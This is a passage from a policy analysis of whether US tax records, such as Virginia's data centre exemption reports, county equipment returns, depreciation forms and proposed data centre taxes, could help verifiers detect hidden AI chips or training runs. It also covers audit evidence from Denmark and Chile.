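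However, the department notes that the operators reported these figures and that nobody validated them independently. Some companies claimed more tax savings than their reported equipment would justify, possibly because they had reported chillers as construction costs. The exemption also covers backup generators and chillers, so the equipment total is less useful for counting chips than the computer class on Loudoun's return.

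The law also bars the state from publishing figures that could identify a company. This hides a lot because the exemption is concentrated. Five companies received 82% of the benefit, according to The Commonwealth Institute's *Virginia data center tax exemption*, which cites the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), the state legislature's audit body. The development agency already has annual spending reports from some of the world's largest owners of computing hardware, but these would omit their purchases in other states.

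The agency's reports could be especially useful when compared with the county returns. An operator has to report enough investment to the state to keep its exemption, but it pays county tax on every dollar of equipment it declares. If it told the state that it had bought $400 million of servers and told the county that it had $250 million, an investigator could ask about the $150 million gap. Some gaps would be due to differences in definitions or in timing, since the state's fiscal year ends in June and the county counts equipment on 1 January.

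JLARC put the cost of the tax break at $1 billion in fiscal 2024, while operators reported $1.3 billion (JoJack, 2025, *JLARC*). One likely reason for the gap is that the operators' figure includes local tax. In its latest review, from November 2026, JLARC put the total for fiscal years 2021 to 2025 at more than $4.05 billion (Scott, 2026, *Data center sales tax break cost state $4 billion over 5 years*). The state gets back 22 cents in state tax for each dollar companies save, not counting the property taxes that counties collect (Potomac Local News, 2026, *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1*).

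The exemption and the reports that come with it have become less secure because of the exemption's cost. Virginia lawmakers considered ending the exemption during the 2026 budget process but kept it, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

### How much of the country do these records cover?

Roughly a dozen states, including Illinois, New York, Ohio and Pennsylvania, don't tax ordinary business equipment, so data centre owners there don't file a return like Loudoun's. In other states, local governments often reduce the tax to attract data centres. Texas offers to cut property tax by 50% or 75% for ten years, and Nevada by up to 75% for up to 20 years, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tax Laws Boost Return-on-Investment for Data Centers* (2026). These reductions can still leave a record, because a county needs to know what the equipment is worth to calculate the reduced bill.

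Sales-tax exemptions are more common. Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, reviewed data centre tax programmes in 36 states, according to WYDaily. Some of these programmes are in states with no equipment tax. Ohio, for instance, exempts approved data centres from sales tax, so the state may have a record of what an operator has bought even though no county taxes the servers. Reporting requirements differ between states, and a verifier would have to combine records that use different years and definitions of equipment.

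Congress could also weaken this source of information. Senator Bernie Moreno of Ohio has proposed a federal tax equal to the full value of any state or local incentive for a data centre (Bramwell, 2026, *Ohio Senator Wants to Wipe Out Data Center Tax Breaks Nationwide*). If operators responded by giving up their exemptions, they would no longer have to file the annual reports those exemptions require.

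## Do companies misreport taxes for the same reasons they would hide a training run?

A company that cheats on income tax usually wants to overstate what its equipment cost, while a company hiding computing power from an AI regulator wants to understate its equipment or leave no record of it. When a company is hiding the chips themselves, these motives partly offset each other, which makes its tax records somewhat more reliable about chips. This doesn't help when the company is hiding only what the chips were used for.

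### What a false record would gain

| What the company wants | How it would have to misstate its equipment | Effect on a verifier's count |
|---|---|---|
| Less federal income tax | Overstate the cost, claim an earlier start date, or deduct equipment it no longer has | Too many chips, or chips too early |
| Less local equipment tax | Understate the cost, or leave out equipment it still has | Too few chips |
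| Less customs duty | Understate the value of imports | Too few chips, if the verifier works from value |
| Higher reported profits | Overestimate how long the equipment will last | None, if the verifier uses the original cost |
| To hide chips | Leave them out | Too few chips |
| To hide a training run on declared chips | No misstatement needed | None |

If the company that paid $375 million for 10,000 accelerators reported paying $450 million, it would save another $15.75 million in federal tax, and a verifier estimating from the reported cost would count 12,000 accelerators.

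A false start date is worth less to a company but could confuse a verifier more. If the servers arrived in December but weren't working until February, claiming December would bring forward a tax saving of $78.75 million by a year, which is worth about $6 million at 8% interest. Companies can also gain by claiming a later date. Hardware acquired after the cut-off in January 2025 earned a much larger first-year deduction than hardware acquired just before it, so a verifier can't assume that false dates are always too early.

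A company can claim deductions for equipment it no longer has only while part of the cost is left to deduct, so writing off the full cost in the first year removes this motive for misreporting.

Companies want low profits on their tax returns, but they also have a strong incentive not to understate profits to investors, as Wamhoff and Gardner (2026) point out in *How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes*, a brief for the left-leaning Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP). Equipment matters to investors and lenders too, because it makes up much of the assets backing their money. A company that left $1 billion of chips off its tax return would therefore have to explain why they were in its published accounts, or mislead its auditors as well.

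### A hidden run needs no false entry

Wasil and colleagues distinguish between unauthorised data centres and unauthorised training runs inside data centres that the verifier already knows about. Tax records could help detect unauthorised data centres, because somebody had to buy the equipment, but they are nearly useless for detecting a secret run on declared equipment.

Suppose the company tells a regulator that its 10,000 accelerators spent the spring answering customers' questions, when they were training a model for 90 days. The purchase price, start date and deduction on its tax return are all still correct. The deduction doesn't even depend on the chips being switched on, since the IRS tells businesses in *Publication 946 (2024), How To Depreciate Property* (2024) to keep depreciating temporarily idle equipment. The company can therefore lie to the regulator without lying to the tax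 office or giving up any tax saving.

The run might leave a trace in the company's income. At the $2.50 per accelerator-hour assumed earlier, a cluster this size could earn $219 million a year if customers rented all of it all the time. Using it for a 90-day run instead would reduce that income by $54 million, or about a quarter. But weak demand, repairs or ordinary research could equally cause such a drop.

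The research credit is a partial exception for rented chips, because a company has to describe its work as research to claim the credit. In the fourth section's example, $1 billion of qualifying rent was worth about $110 million in credit. A developer that wanted no record of the research anywhere would have to give that up. But if the AI regulator can't see the tax return, the developer could claim the credit honestly and still mislead the regulator.

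### The price of leaving chips out

Hiding the chips themselves is more expensive. A company that leaves them off its return loses the deduction, and the price of doing so is roughly:

cost of the chips × tax rate × chance of ever using the deduction × discount for delay

A profitable company that could use the whole deduction at once would lose 21% of the cost, or $210 million on $1 billion of accelerators. The other rows below change one or more of the terms:

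| Owner of $1 billion of accelerators | Value of the deduction today |
|---|---|
| Profitable company | $210 million |
| Profitable company also paying 6% state tax | About $257 million |
| Company with losses that expects to use the deduction in five years | About $130 million |
| Company with losses and an even chance of using it in five years or never | About $65 million |
| Owner that pays no US income tax | $0 |

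The 6% state corporate tax rate is the national average that ITEP uses, and the total allows for the federal deduction for state tax. Some of the state saving would arrive later, because several states don't follow the federal write-off. The rows for companies with losses use a 10% annual discount rate.

A company with losses can carry the unused deduction forward indefinitely, but Wamhoff and Gardner explain that past losses can offset only 80% of taxable income in any year. A developer with $1 billion of old losses and $1 billion of taxable income could deduct $800 million that year, leaving it with $42 million in tax and $200 million of losses to carry forward. Several AI developers have unused losses, so the owners a verifier worries about most may have relatively little to lose by staying silent.

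Some very profitable companies also pay little tax. ITEP found that 706 profitable US corporations paid an average of 10.4% in federal income tax for 2025, and that 114 of them paid nothing. Amazon's tax bill fell to $1.2 billion on $89 billion of profit, according to Quartz. But even a company with a low average rate can save up to $210 million from another $1 billion of deductions, as long as it has taxable income left to reduce. If it has none left, the deduction would mostly add to the losses it carries forward to later years.

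Very large companies may also face a 15% minimum tax based on the profits they report to shareholders. Congress let them subtract accelerated depreciation from those profits, so the deduction keeps most of its value. A company paying the minimum tax would save $150 million immediately on $1 billion of accelerators, and could recover the other $60 million later through a credit.

The price of hiding the chips is also lower where local governments tax equipment. At the Loudoun County rates given earlier, a company would owe about $68 million over six years on $1 billion of new servers. Also leaving them off the local return would save it about $54 million, after accounting for the lost federal deduction for that tax. The net price would fall from $210 million to about $156 million.

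The cost of hiding chips falls much further if the company only needs to hide them temporarily. Companies can generally claim missed depreciation later, so a profitable company that declared its chips after two years would lose only the use of the tax savings in the meantime, worth about $36 million at a 10% discount rate. Declaring the chips would reveal when the company had bought them, which would matter if the verifier could still impose a penalty.

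### What secrecy might be worth

After the tax deduction, $1 billion of chips costs a profitable company $790 million. A company that hid the chips would lose the deduction and pay the full $1 billion, about 27% more. Whether that would deter it depends on what it would gain by hiding them.

Under present US law, that cost would probably deter an ordinary company from hiding a training run. California's SB 53 sets penalties of up to $1 million, as *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* notes, and requires disclosure without limiting how much a developer may train. Giving up $210 million to avoid a $1 million penalty would make no sense unless the developer had another reason for secrecy, such as keeping its plans from competitors.

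The comparison is closer in Europe. A company that leaves hardware off its tax return loses the deduction on it, so it loses less if it has less to hide. As little as $25 million of equipment could be enough to reach the EU's threshold in 90 days. The deduction on that is worth $5.25 million, which is less than the maximum fine for a provider of €15 million or 3% of its turnover, whichever is higher. Under a treaty that capped training at 10^24 FLOP, the equipment would cost about $2.5 million and the deduction would be worth around $500,000. The tax incentive to report hardware is therefore weakest under the strictest rules, when companies would have the most reason to hide it. The incentive also weakens as chips improve, because the deduction lost per unit of computing power falls by about a third each year at the average rate of improvement from 2023 to 2025.

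A developer facing an outright ban would compare the deduction with the model's whole value. If it expected to make $2 billion from a model it couldn't legally train, losing $210 million would be a modest extra cost. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* estimates that training a model out of regulators' sight could already roughly triple hardware spending, and suggests that developers might accept such costs if regulation held them back. It also considers private purchases on this scale easy to detect in a market economy. The risk of a supplier or employee revealing the chips is therefore likely to matter more to such a developer than the tax.

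The deduction would have almost no effect on a government. If a state-owned company gave up $210 million of tax savings, its government would collect the money and could give it back. A military laboratory or public university that pays no income tax has no deduction to lose. A foreign company with no business in the US has no US deduction to lose, although it may have one at home.

A further weakness is that the tax office has little financial reason to look for unreported chips. Examiners look mainly for deductions that are too large, whereas a company that leaves out $1 billion of accelerators deducts too little and pays too much income tax. An examiner might still come across the chips while checking something else, but finding them would probably lead to a refund.

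### Do opposed incentives make the records check themselves?

The best argument for using tax records is that they make it costly for a profitable company to hide its equipment. To get its $210 million, the company has to tell the IRS that it bought the equipment, which would contradict any claim to an AI regulator that it has none. It can avoid the contradiction by giving up the deduction, but then it loses the $210 million.

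This only works if somebody compares the statements, as the history of import taxes shows. A US company that buys goods from a foreign affiliate can reduce its taxable profit by reporting a high price to the IRS, and reduce its duty by reporting a low one to customs. The official explanation of the 1986 tax act, quoted in van Herksen's *Transfer Pricing and Customs Valuation* (2021), described both incentives. Reporting to two offices did not automatically prevent this. In a 1976 case, *Brittingham v. Commissioner*, the Tax Court let an importer report a higher price for income tax than for customs.

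Congress responded in 1986 with section 1059A of the tax code. When a company imports goods from a related seller, the amount it includes in its tax basis for any cost can't exceed the amount it reported to customs for that cost. The rule wouldn't apply to a developer buying directly from Nvidia, but it could apply if a foreign subsidiary bought the chips and sold them to its US parent.

Even between related companies, section 1059A leaves gaps. The IRS (2025) considered one in a letter to an importer that bought finished goods from its foreign parent. Customs had told the importer to value the goods at their US resale price minus expenses. The IRS decided that the resulting value didn't limit the importer's tax basis, because it came from a formula and wasn't a cost the importer had paid.

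A more basic problem is that two matching figures can both be false. Suppose a US company buys chips from an affiliate that pays no tax, and overstates the price by $100 million to both the IRS and customs. It saves $21 million in income tax. If the duty is 10%, it owes customs another $10 million, but it can deduct that as part of the cost of the chips, which reduces the net expense to $7.9 million. The company is $13.1 million better off, and both agencies have the same false figure. The duty would have to be about 27% to cancel out the tax saving. If the chips were duty-free, overstating the price wouldn't increase the company's customs bill, so it would have no incentive from customs to report the true price.

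Local equipment taxes have the same limitation. In Loudoun, each extra $100 million of new servers on the county return would add about $5.4 million in county tax over six years, after the federal deduction, much less than the $21 million saved in federal tax. A company that overstated its equipment consistently to both tax authorities would gain. A verifier would still need the chipmaker's invoice to find the true figure.

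Companies seem to change what they report when authorities compare figures. Blouin, Robinson and Seidman (2018), in *Conflicting Transfer Pricing Incentives and the Role of Coordination*, studied US multinationals that couldn't minimise income tax and customs duty with the same price. They found that these companies' prices changed when the income tax and customs authorities coordinated their enforcement, and also when a company's own tax and customs staff coordinated. They suggest that companies might use this internal coordination to lower their total tax. A verifier therefore can't assume that consistent records are honest.

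The two offices also need to measure the same thing. Diller, Lorenz and colleagues (2024) studied companies that face two tax authorities and found that the deterrent effect of greater transparency disappears when the authorities' standards are inconsistent. As evidence from practice, they quote a partner at one of the four largest accounting firms who has seen taxpayers set different prices in anticipation of an audit. In the US, the IRS and customs still "lack meaningful coordination", according to Financier Worldwide's *When tariffs and transfer pricing collide*. A tax return and a compute declaration would have even less in common, since one is in dollars and the other in chips or FLOP.

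Opposed incentives between tax offices don't help verify how a company uses its chips. Under present law, a company generally owes the same federal and local tax on its own equipment whether it is training a model or serving customers, so no office gains revenue by proving that a training run took place. Congress could give an office that incentive by making a tax depend on AI use, but companies would then have a new reason to misreport that use.

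They can also be wrong about where the chips are. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 10,000 accelerators are now at an undeclared site, but its asset register still lists all 10,000 at the original one. A verifier who relied on the register would find nothing missing, so someone would have to count the machines. At the speed and utilisation given in the first section, the 2,000 chips could reach the European threshold in 145 days. The error adds nothing to the company's federal tax because it has already deducted the chips. Under a local tax like Loudoun's, the company would owe tax on equipment that wasn't there, but only about $1.9 million in the year after purchase.

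### Mismatches with honest explanations

If a verifier did compare the records, it would find many differences between those of honest companies. The largest may come from choices that the law allows. For 2025, the IRS (2026) let companies deduct 40% of the cost of qualifying equipment at the start instead of 100%, and they could also opt out of the bonus. Three companies that each bought $1 billion of servers could therefore report very different first-year deductions:

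| Choice | First-year deduction |
|---|---|
| Full bonus | $1 billion |
| 40% bonus, then normal depreciation on the rest | $520 million |
| No bonus | $200 million |

A verifier who treated the deduction as the cost of the equipment would conclude that the first company had five times as many chips as the third.

The usual gap between taxable and published profits can also be very large. Michel's *Did 88 Corporations Really Pay No Income Tax on Billions of Profits?*, a reply to ITEP, gives the example of a firm that reports $9 million of profit but pays no federal income tax because it has spent everything it earned on new manufacturing capacity.

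Customs values differ from tax basis for more practical reasons. The IRS lists freight, insurance and assembly after import among the costs that basis can include but customs value may leave out. If a company imported servers valued at $300 million and spent another $30 million on delivery and setup, its tax basis would be $330 million. If each server cost $300,000 and held eight accelerators, a verifier could mistake the $30 million difference for 100 extra servers containing 800 accelerators.

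Sometimes chips belong in customs records but not on the importer's depreciation form. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for imports of AI hardware far above what a region's declared data centres need. But a distributor that imports 10,000 accelerators for resale holds them as inventory, which it can't depreciate. Customs would record the shipment, while the distributor's depreciation form would correctly omit it. The buyers might not put the chips into service until the following year.

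Because honest differences are so common, a mismatch would be weak evidence that a company is hiding chips. Suppose one company in 100 is hiding chips, and a comparison flags 90% of those companies but also 30% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 companies, it would flag 90 that were hiding chips and 2,970 that were not, so only about 3% of the flagged companies would be hiding any. These rates are invented, but the result would be similar whenever hiding is rare and the comparison often flags honest companies.

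The verifier could clear most of these companies by asking for a few more documents. If the difference is due to timing, the missing equipment should appear in the next year's records. If it is due to classification, the same cost should appear under another heading. If it is due to valuation, the invoices and packing lists should show the same number of chips even though the dollar figures differ. A company that can't explain the difference in any of these ways would be a much better candidate for an inspection.

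## What happens if the tax bill depends on whether a site does AI?

Under current US law, a company owes the same tax on its accelerators whatever they compute. Members of Congress proposed several changes to that in 2026, but none had become law by early December. Any bill that hasn't passed lapses when this Congress ends in January 2027.

The U.S. Senate's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026) is the proposal closest to a verifier's question. It would take bonus depreciation away from data centres that do more than a certain amount of AI work. Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced it on 21 July as S. 5054.

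### The 20% test

S. 5054 would deny the bonus to "any property used in an AI data center". An AI data center is a structure or group of structures dedicated to running computing and network equipment, including at least one graphics processing unit, and to providing data storage, processing and transport. At least 20% of it must also be used to develop or operate AI. The change would apply to property that companies place in service after the bill becomes law.

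The one-GPU condition would exclude very few large sites. But the bill defines a GPU as a circuit designed to speed up image rendering and graphics as well as parallel computation. Google's TPUs don't render images, so the owner of a site with only TPUs might argue that the site doesn't meet the condition.

The bill takes its definition of AI from a 2020 law, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition is broad enough to include software that ranks social media posts or screens card payments, so a site could pass the 20% threshold without running any chatbots. The phrase "developing or operating" covers both training and inference, which a verifier would want to separate.

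Sites certified Gold or Platinum under LEED, a rating system for green buildings, would keep the bonus no matter how much AI they ran. The Department of Energy and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could jointly accept an equivalent standard.

For leased sites, the bill would apply an older Treasury regulation that broadly classifies leased property as if the tenant owned it. The effect on servers may be small, because tax law already classifies computers by what they are. A bigger problem is that owners would need to know whether their tenants do AI, and the bill doesn't require tenants to tell them.

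### One site, five answers

Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson point out in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the bill has no method for measuring the 20%. The choice of method could decide the result.

Suppose a site has two buildings. One holds the 10,000 accelerators from the earlier example, which cost $375 million and draw 10 megawatts. The other holds ordinary servers that cost $300 million and draw 15 megawatts. Over a year, the accelerators run for a total of 75 million hours, all on AI, and the ordinary processors run for a total of 425 million hours on other work.

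| Measure | AI part | Whole site | AI share | Keeps the bonus? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor area | 12,000 sq ft | 100,000 sq ft | 12% | Yes |
| Hours, all processors | 75 million | 500 million | 15% | Yes |
| Power | 10 MW | 25 MW | 40% | No |
| Cost of servers | $375 million | $675 million | 56% | No |
| Hours, accelerators only | 75 million | 75 million | 100% | No |

If the whole site counts as one AI data centre, the ordinary servers lose the bonus too, because the rule covers everything in the data centre. If the two buildings count as separate data centres, only the $375 million of AI servers lose the bonus. The bill doesn't define where one group of structures ends and another begins.

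The bill doesn't set a period for the test either. A company claims the bonus for the year the servers start up, but the site might do 10% AI that autumn and 60% the following spring. The bill has no rule for taking the bonus back in that case.

The Treasury would have to settle all this by regulation. It would probably prefer a test based on cost or floor area, since companies already have documents for these that an examiner could check. Such a test would add little to a record of compute use. A test based on accelerator-hours would add much more, because owners would need to keep something like the computer log that Congress required in 1984.

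Even an accurate figure for the share of a site's power used for AI would be a poor measure of how much AI work the site does. A 500-megawatt site that used 19% of its power for AI would count as an ordinary data centre. But that 19% is 95 megawatts, enough to run about 39,000 GB300 chips, which could reach California's threshold in about 15 days at 40% utilisation.

### What understating AI use would be worth

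Without the bonus, the owner would write off the servers on the normal five-year schedule. At an 8% discount rate, and with the first deduction at the same time in both cases, each dollar of cost would give deductions worth:

0.20 + 0.32/1.08 + 0.192/1.08² + 0.1152/1.08³ + 0.1152/1.08⁴ + 0.0576/1.08⁵ ≈ 0.876

Losing the bonus would therefore cost a profitable company 12.4% of the deduction's value, or about $26 million per $1 billion of equipment at the 21% tax rate. The cost would be $17 million at a 5% discount rate and $31 million at 10%. First-year tax would rise by $168 million, but the company would get that money back over the next five years.

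Losing the bonus on all its servers would cost the two-building site's owner about $17.5 million. The owner could avoid this by falsely reporting an AI share below 20%. Someone hiding a training run might want to make the same false statement, so tax and secrecy would now both be reasons to underreport AI use.

The damage would probably be limited to mixed sites, since the owner of a building full of accelerators could hardly claim that AI accounts for less than 20% of its use. Once a site is treated as over the 20% threshold, its owner has no tax reason to understate the AI share, and the tax is the same whether the chips are used to train models or to serve customers. A developer with large losses would also gain little from the bonus, so it would have little reason to lie to get it.

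The test would help a verifier in some ways. The IRS would collect more tax by proving that a site does AI, so examiners would have a reason to ask for job logs and customer contracts. Reporting a false AI share would also misstate the tax owed, which already carries penalties.

The depreciation form would also become more informative. If AI data centres lost the bonus, the cost of their servers would go on line 19b, the line for five-year equipment, while most other companies' equipment stayed in the bonus total on line 14. Line 19b would then give a rough total of a company's new AI-site equipment, though it would also include ordinary servers at those sites and anything for which the company had declined the bonus.

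Green-certified sites would be missing from that total, because their tax exemption would also spare them from stating their AI share. An owner with $10 billion of equipment could save about $260 million by getting a Gold certificate, so the largest AI sites have the most to gain from the exemption.

### Electricity reports from 25 megawatts

A separate part of S. 5054 would require reports from data centres with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they do AI. Operators would report their monthly electricity use, their peak demand, their water use, their backup power and their power usage effectiveness (the site's total electricity divided by the amount that reaches the computers).

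These figures can set an upper limit on how much computing a site did. Suppose a 25-megawatt site reports 12,000 megawatt-hours for a month and a power usage effectiveness of 1.2. About 10,000 megawatt-hours then reached the computers. If the computers were all accelerators drawing about a kilowatt each, they ran for 10 million accelerator-hours, enough for 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP at the speed and utilisation in the first section. Newer chips could do about twice as much with the same electricity.

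The reports would be easier to check than an AI share. The Department of Energy and the EPA, or a state that chose to collect the reports, could ask the electricity company for its own figures. The legislation would override any confidentiality agreement that prevented the company from sharing them. The agencies would publish the reports they received. An operator that knowingly filed a false one would face a penalty of up to $100,000 a day, which could reach $36.5 million in a year.

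Operators report electricity "contracted for or consumed", and the contracted amount could be much higher than actual use. The annual report is also slow. It covers the previous calendar year and is due by 31 December, so a run in January 2028 might not show up until the end of 2029. But operators of new sites would have to send estimates at least 180 days before opening, and these would be among the few records to reach an outsider before a training run began.

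The reports would not cover a site just under 25 megawatts. Such a site could hold roughly 10,000 GB300 chips and reach California's threshold in about two months.

### An excise tax that needs costs by site

Other proposals cover data centres generally. A House bill from September would deny them full bonus depreciation and Opportunity Zone tax benefits, which are meant for investment in poorer areas, according to the Office of Congressman Chris Pappas' *Pappas Helps Introduce New Legislation to Stop Tax Giveaways for Data Centers* (2026). Such a rule would not depend on a site's AI share, so it would give owners no reason to misstate that share.

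Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Finance Committee, went further in August. The Democratic staff's *Proposal for the Taxation of Data Centers* would withdraw the same two benefits from new data centres and end the favourable treatment of rent they pay to real estate investment trusts. It would also tax data centre operators' gross receipts through an excise tax at a low single-digit rate.

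The excise tax would require several records that the IRS doesn't routinely get:

| Part of the tax | Record it would need |
|---|---|
| Relief for equipment from before 2024 | Unadjusted basis at each site, by year |
| Minimum receipts for the largest operators and their suppliers | Each site's asset costs, rent, wages and electricity |
| Test for a "massive" operator | The company's total unadjusted basis in data centre assets |
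| Test for a "major payor" | A customer's yearly spending on data centre services, and its share of each site |

The relief is proportional, so a site with $1 million of assets from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20% less tax. The minimum is for companies such as Google that use their own data centres and so have no separate receipts to tax. The staff would estimate what a site's receipts should have been by adding a profit margin to its costs, and tax that amount if it was higher than the actual receipts.

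The paper's example of a massive operator is a company with more than $25 billion of data centre assets. By the third section's figures, $25 billion would pay for about 270,000 GB300 chips with their buildings and power supply. A major payor might be a customer that spends at least $2 billion a year, and the minimum would apply to any site where such a customer used more than half the services. To apply that rule, somebody would have to record which customer dominated which site. That record would link chips to their users, a link that cloud contracts usually hide.

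But $2 billion is a very high threshold for a verifier. At $2.50 per accelerator-hour, that sum would buy about 1.2 × 10^27 FLOP, more than ten times California's threshold. Reaching the European threshold would cost about $17 million. A large customer could also fall outside the rule by using less than half of each of several sites for ordinary business reasons.

The excise tax would give operators a motive to understate what their equipment cost, but income tax gives them a stronger motive to overstate it. Suppose the excise rate is 3%, and a site's minimum receipts include a fifth of its equipment cost each year plus a 10% margin. Overstating the cost by $100 million would add about $3.3 million of excise tax over five years but save about $18 million in income tax, even without bonus depreciation.

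AI would affect liability for this tax only in marginal cases. For example, a company's small in-house computing department would be exempt unless the company sold AI, cloud computing or similar services.

Wyden released draft legislation on 23 October. The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026) describes an excise tax on operators and adds research credits to the list of tax breaks that data centres would lose. The announcement doesn't give a rate or thresholds. If the loss of research credits covered rented computing, developers would no longer have a reason to tell the IRS how much they had spent on it for each product, which is probably the most useful information for a verifier on any current federal form.

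### Taxes on electricity and tokens

U.S. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed taxing electricity directly. Her *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026* would charge data centres above 1 megawatt one cent per kilowatt-hour. Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* that Salinas expects this to raise $1.76 billion a year. A 90-day run on the example's 10,000 accelerators would owe $216,000. An operator could cut its tax by understating its electricity use, but the power company has its own meter readings for grid power. The threshold is also low enough to include clusters that Warner's reports would not cover.

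Virginia has already taken this approach. In 2026 it kept its tax exemptions for data centres but added a surtax on their electricity, according to TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites Its AI Data Center Tax Bargain* (2026).

A token tax would produce a record of what AI companies sell. Tokens are the short chunks of text that language models read and write, and companies often charge by the token. U.S. Representative Greg Casar's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) would tax companies that develop large general-purpose models or sell access to them. They would pay on the value of their tokens or on their AI revenue, whichever was higher. Casar wants both measures so that companies can't avoid the tax by redefining a token, according to an interview on TaxProf Blog. The rate would rise with unemployment.

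A tax on token sales would record inference, not training. It could still help with compute accounting, because a developer hiding a training run would need to explain what its chips had been doing. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token, inference needs roughly two operations per parameter, or 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. To pass off the first section's run of 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP as customer work, the developer would have to claim about 155 trillion extra tokens. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, those sales would total $155 million, and the developer would owe about $1.6 million for each percentage point of tax.

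That is a small price, but it sets the tax motive against the secrecy motive, which Warner's test doesn't. However, a company whose AI revenue was already well above the value of its tokens could claim more tokens without owing any more tax.

A government that taxed the computing used for training would need to know how much was used, which is also what a verifier wants to know. Gordon and Patel object in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that such a tax would discourage the training that improves models, and that the tax base would shrink as training became more efficient. The tax would also give every developer a financial reason to underreport its computing use.

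### Revenue estimates and objections

Lautz and colleagues, who work at the Tax Foundation, a think tank that favours treating all investment alike, estimate that Warner's bill would raise $29.9 billion from 2027 to 2036. The range is wide, largely because they had to guess how many data centres do 20% AI:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres above the 20% threshold | 35% | 50% | 70% |
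| Otherwise covered sites with a green certificate | 25% | 10% | 0% |
| Equipment losing the bonus in 2027 | $37.9 billion | $65.0 billion | $101.1 billion |
| Revenue, 2027 to 2036 | $17.5 billion | $29.9 billion | $46.6 billion |

The central estimate falls to $18.2 billion after allowing for slightly slower economic growth. Most of the money would come early. The bill would raise $6.9 billion in 2027 but lose $1.1 billion in 2036, when companies would take deductions that the bill had delayed.

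Lautz and colleagues argue that so little lasting revenue doesn't justify the extra complexity, and that both Warner's and Wyden's plans could push data centres abroad. Such a move would be a real loss for a verifier, because it would put the chips out of reach of most US tax records. They also warn that a gross receipts tax can be much heavier than it looks. A 4% tax takes 40% of the profit of a company with a 10% margin, and twice the profit of one with a 2% margin. The Cato Institute (2026) adds that the burden would fall hardest on the least profitable operators, whereas Wyden says the tax is aimed at the largest companies. Roundtable Weekly's *Senate Proposal Would Impose Tax Penalties on Data Centers* (2026), from a property industry group, complains that data centre equipment would get a slower write-off than the same equipment used for other purposes.

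Supporters reply that data centres don't need the help. Wyden's staff put the largest cloud companies' spending on them at roughly $700 billion in 2026. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, calculates that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, while the leading AI developers made no profit and so paid no federal corporate income tax. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute, who opposes blocking data centres, also told readers in August that companies would build them without subsidies, according to Leddy.

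Nobody outside the companies and the tax authorities knows how much of the bonus goes to AI. In September 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation which companies were benefiting from it. The committee had estimated that extending the full bonus would cost $362.7 billion over ten years, according to Warren (2025).

A year later, Warren and Senators Tina Smith and Jeff Merkley wrote directly to the heads of Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet to ask what they had deducted for AI and data centres under the 2025 law (Almazora, 2026, *AI tax breaks draw Warren probe of Meta, Google, Amazon, Microsoft*). Meta's federal income tax had fallen from $9.6 billion in 2024 to $2.8 billion in 2025 on roughly the same profit. The letters don't compel an answer, and any company that replied would have to decide for itself which deductions counted as AI, so the four totals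 might not be comparable.

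## How well do tax authorities catch false records?

A tax office can easily catch a false figure if someone else has already sent it the true one, but otherwise it has to carry out an audit. Studies in Denmark, Chile and Ecuador show how much difference this third-party reporting makes. The IRS receives very few third-party reports on equipment purchases, so a verifier would depend mainly on audits.

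### Danish wages and Chilean receipts

*Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (Kleven, Knudsen et al., 2011) reports an experiment with the Danish tax authority on more than 40,000 people. The authority thoroughly audited a random half of them and did not audit the rest. The next year, it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

Employers, banks and other institutions report about 95% of Danish income directly to the tax office. Audits found that people had failed to declare only about 0.3% of this income, compared with roughly 40% of the income that no one else reported. Audits and threatening letters made people declare more self-reported income the following year, but had no effect on the income that institutions reported, presumably because there was little left to correct.

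The true gap may be even wider, since auditors can miss income that leaves no trace. But the study covered individuals, and an employee would struggle to get a large employer to falsify a wage report. Two companies that trade with each other might more easily agree on a false record.

*No Taxation without Information* (Pomeranz, 2015) studied companies in Chile, which has a value-added tax (VAT) of 19%. A company pays the tax on its sales minus its purchases. To deduct a purchase, it needs a receipt from its supplier, so a sale between two companies normally appears in both sets of books. The buyer would like to overstate the price, and the seller would like to understate it. Consumers can't deduct anything, so they have no reason to ask for a receipt.

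The Chilean tax authority sent letters to about 102,000 randomly chosen firms, warning them that they could face an audit if it found irregularities. Pomeranz compared these firms with about 307,000 that got no letter. The letters raised the median VAT payment by about 12% at first, but the effect disappeared after about 15 months.

The increase came almost entirely from sales to consumers. Among firms that sold to both consumers and companies, the letter raised the chance of declaring higher consumer sales than a year earlier by 1.33 percentage points. The effect for sales to companies was 0.12 points, too small to distinguish from zero. Pomeranz concludes that firms already reported sales to companies more honestly because they knew an audit could expose a mismatch.

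In another experiment, the authority planned to audit 5,600 very small firms it suspected of evasion, and warned half of them in advance. The warned firms' suppliers became about 4 percentage points more likely to declare more VAT than a year earlier, while the warned firms' customers showed no clear change. This fits the theory, because a buyer that expects an audit will want proper receipts, and its supplier then has to declare the sales.

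This evidence is indirect because Pomeranz measured how firms reacted to letters, not how much they had hidden. The letter experiment also left out very large firms, and the authority audited only about 27% of the 5,600, partly because of an earthquake.

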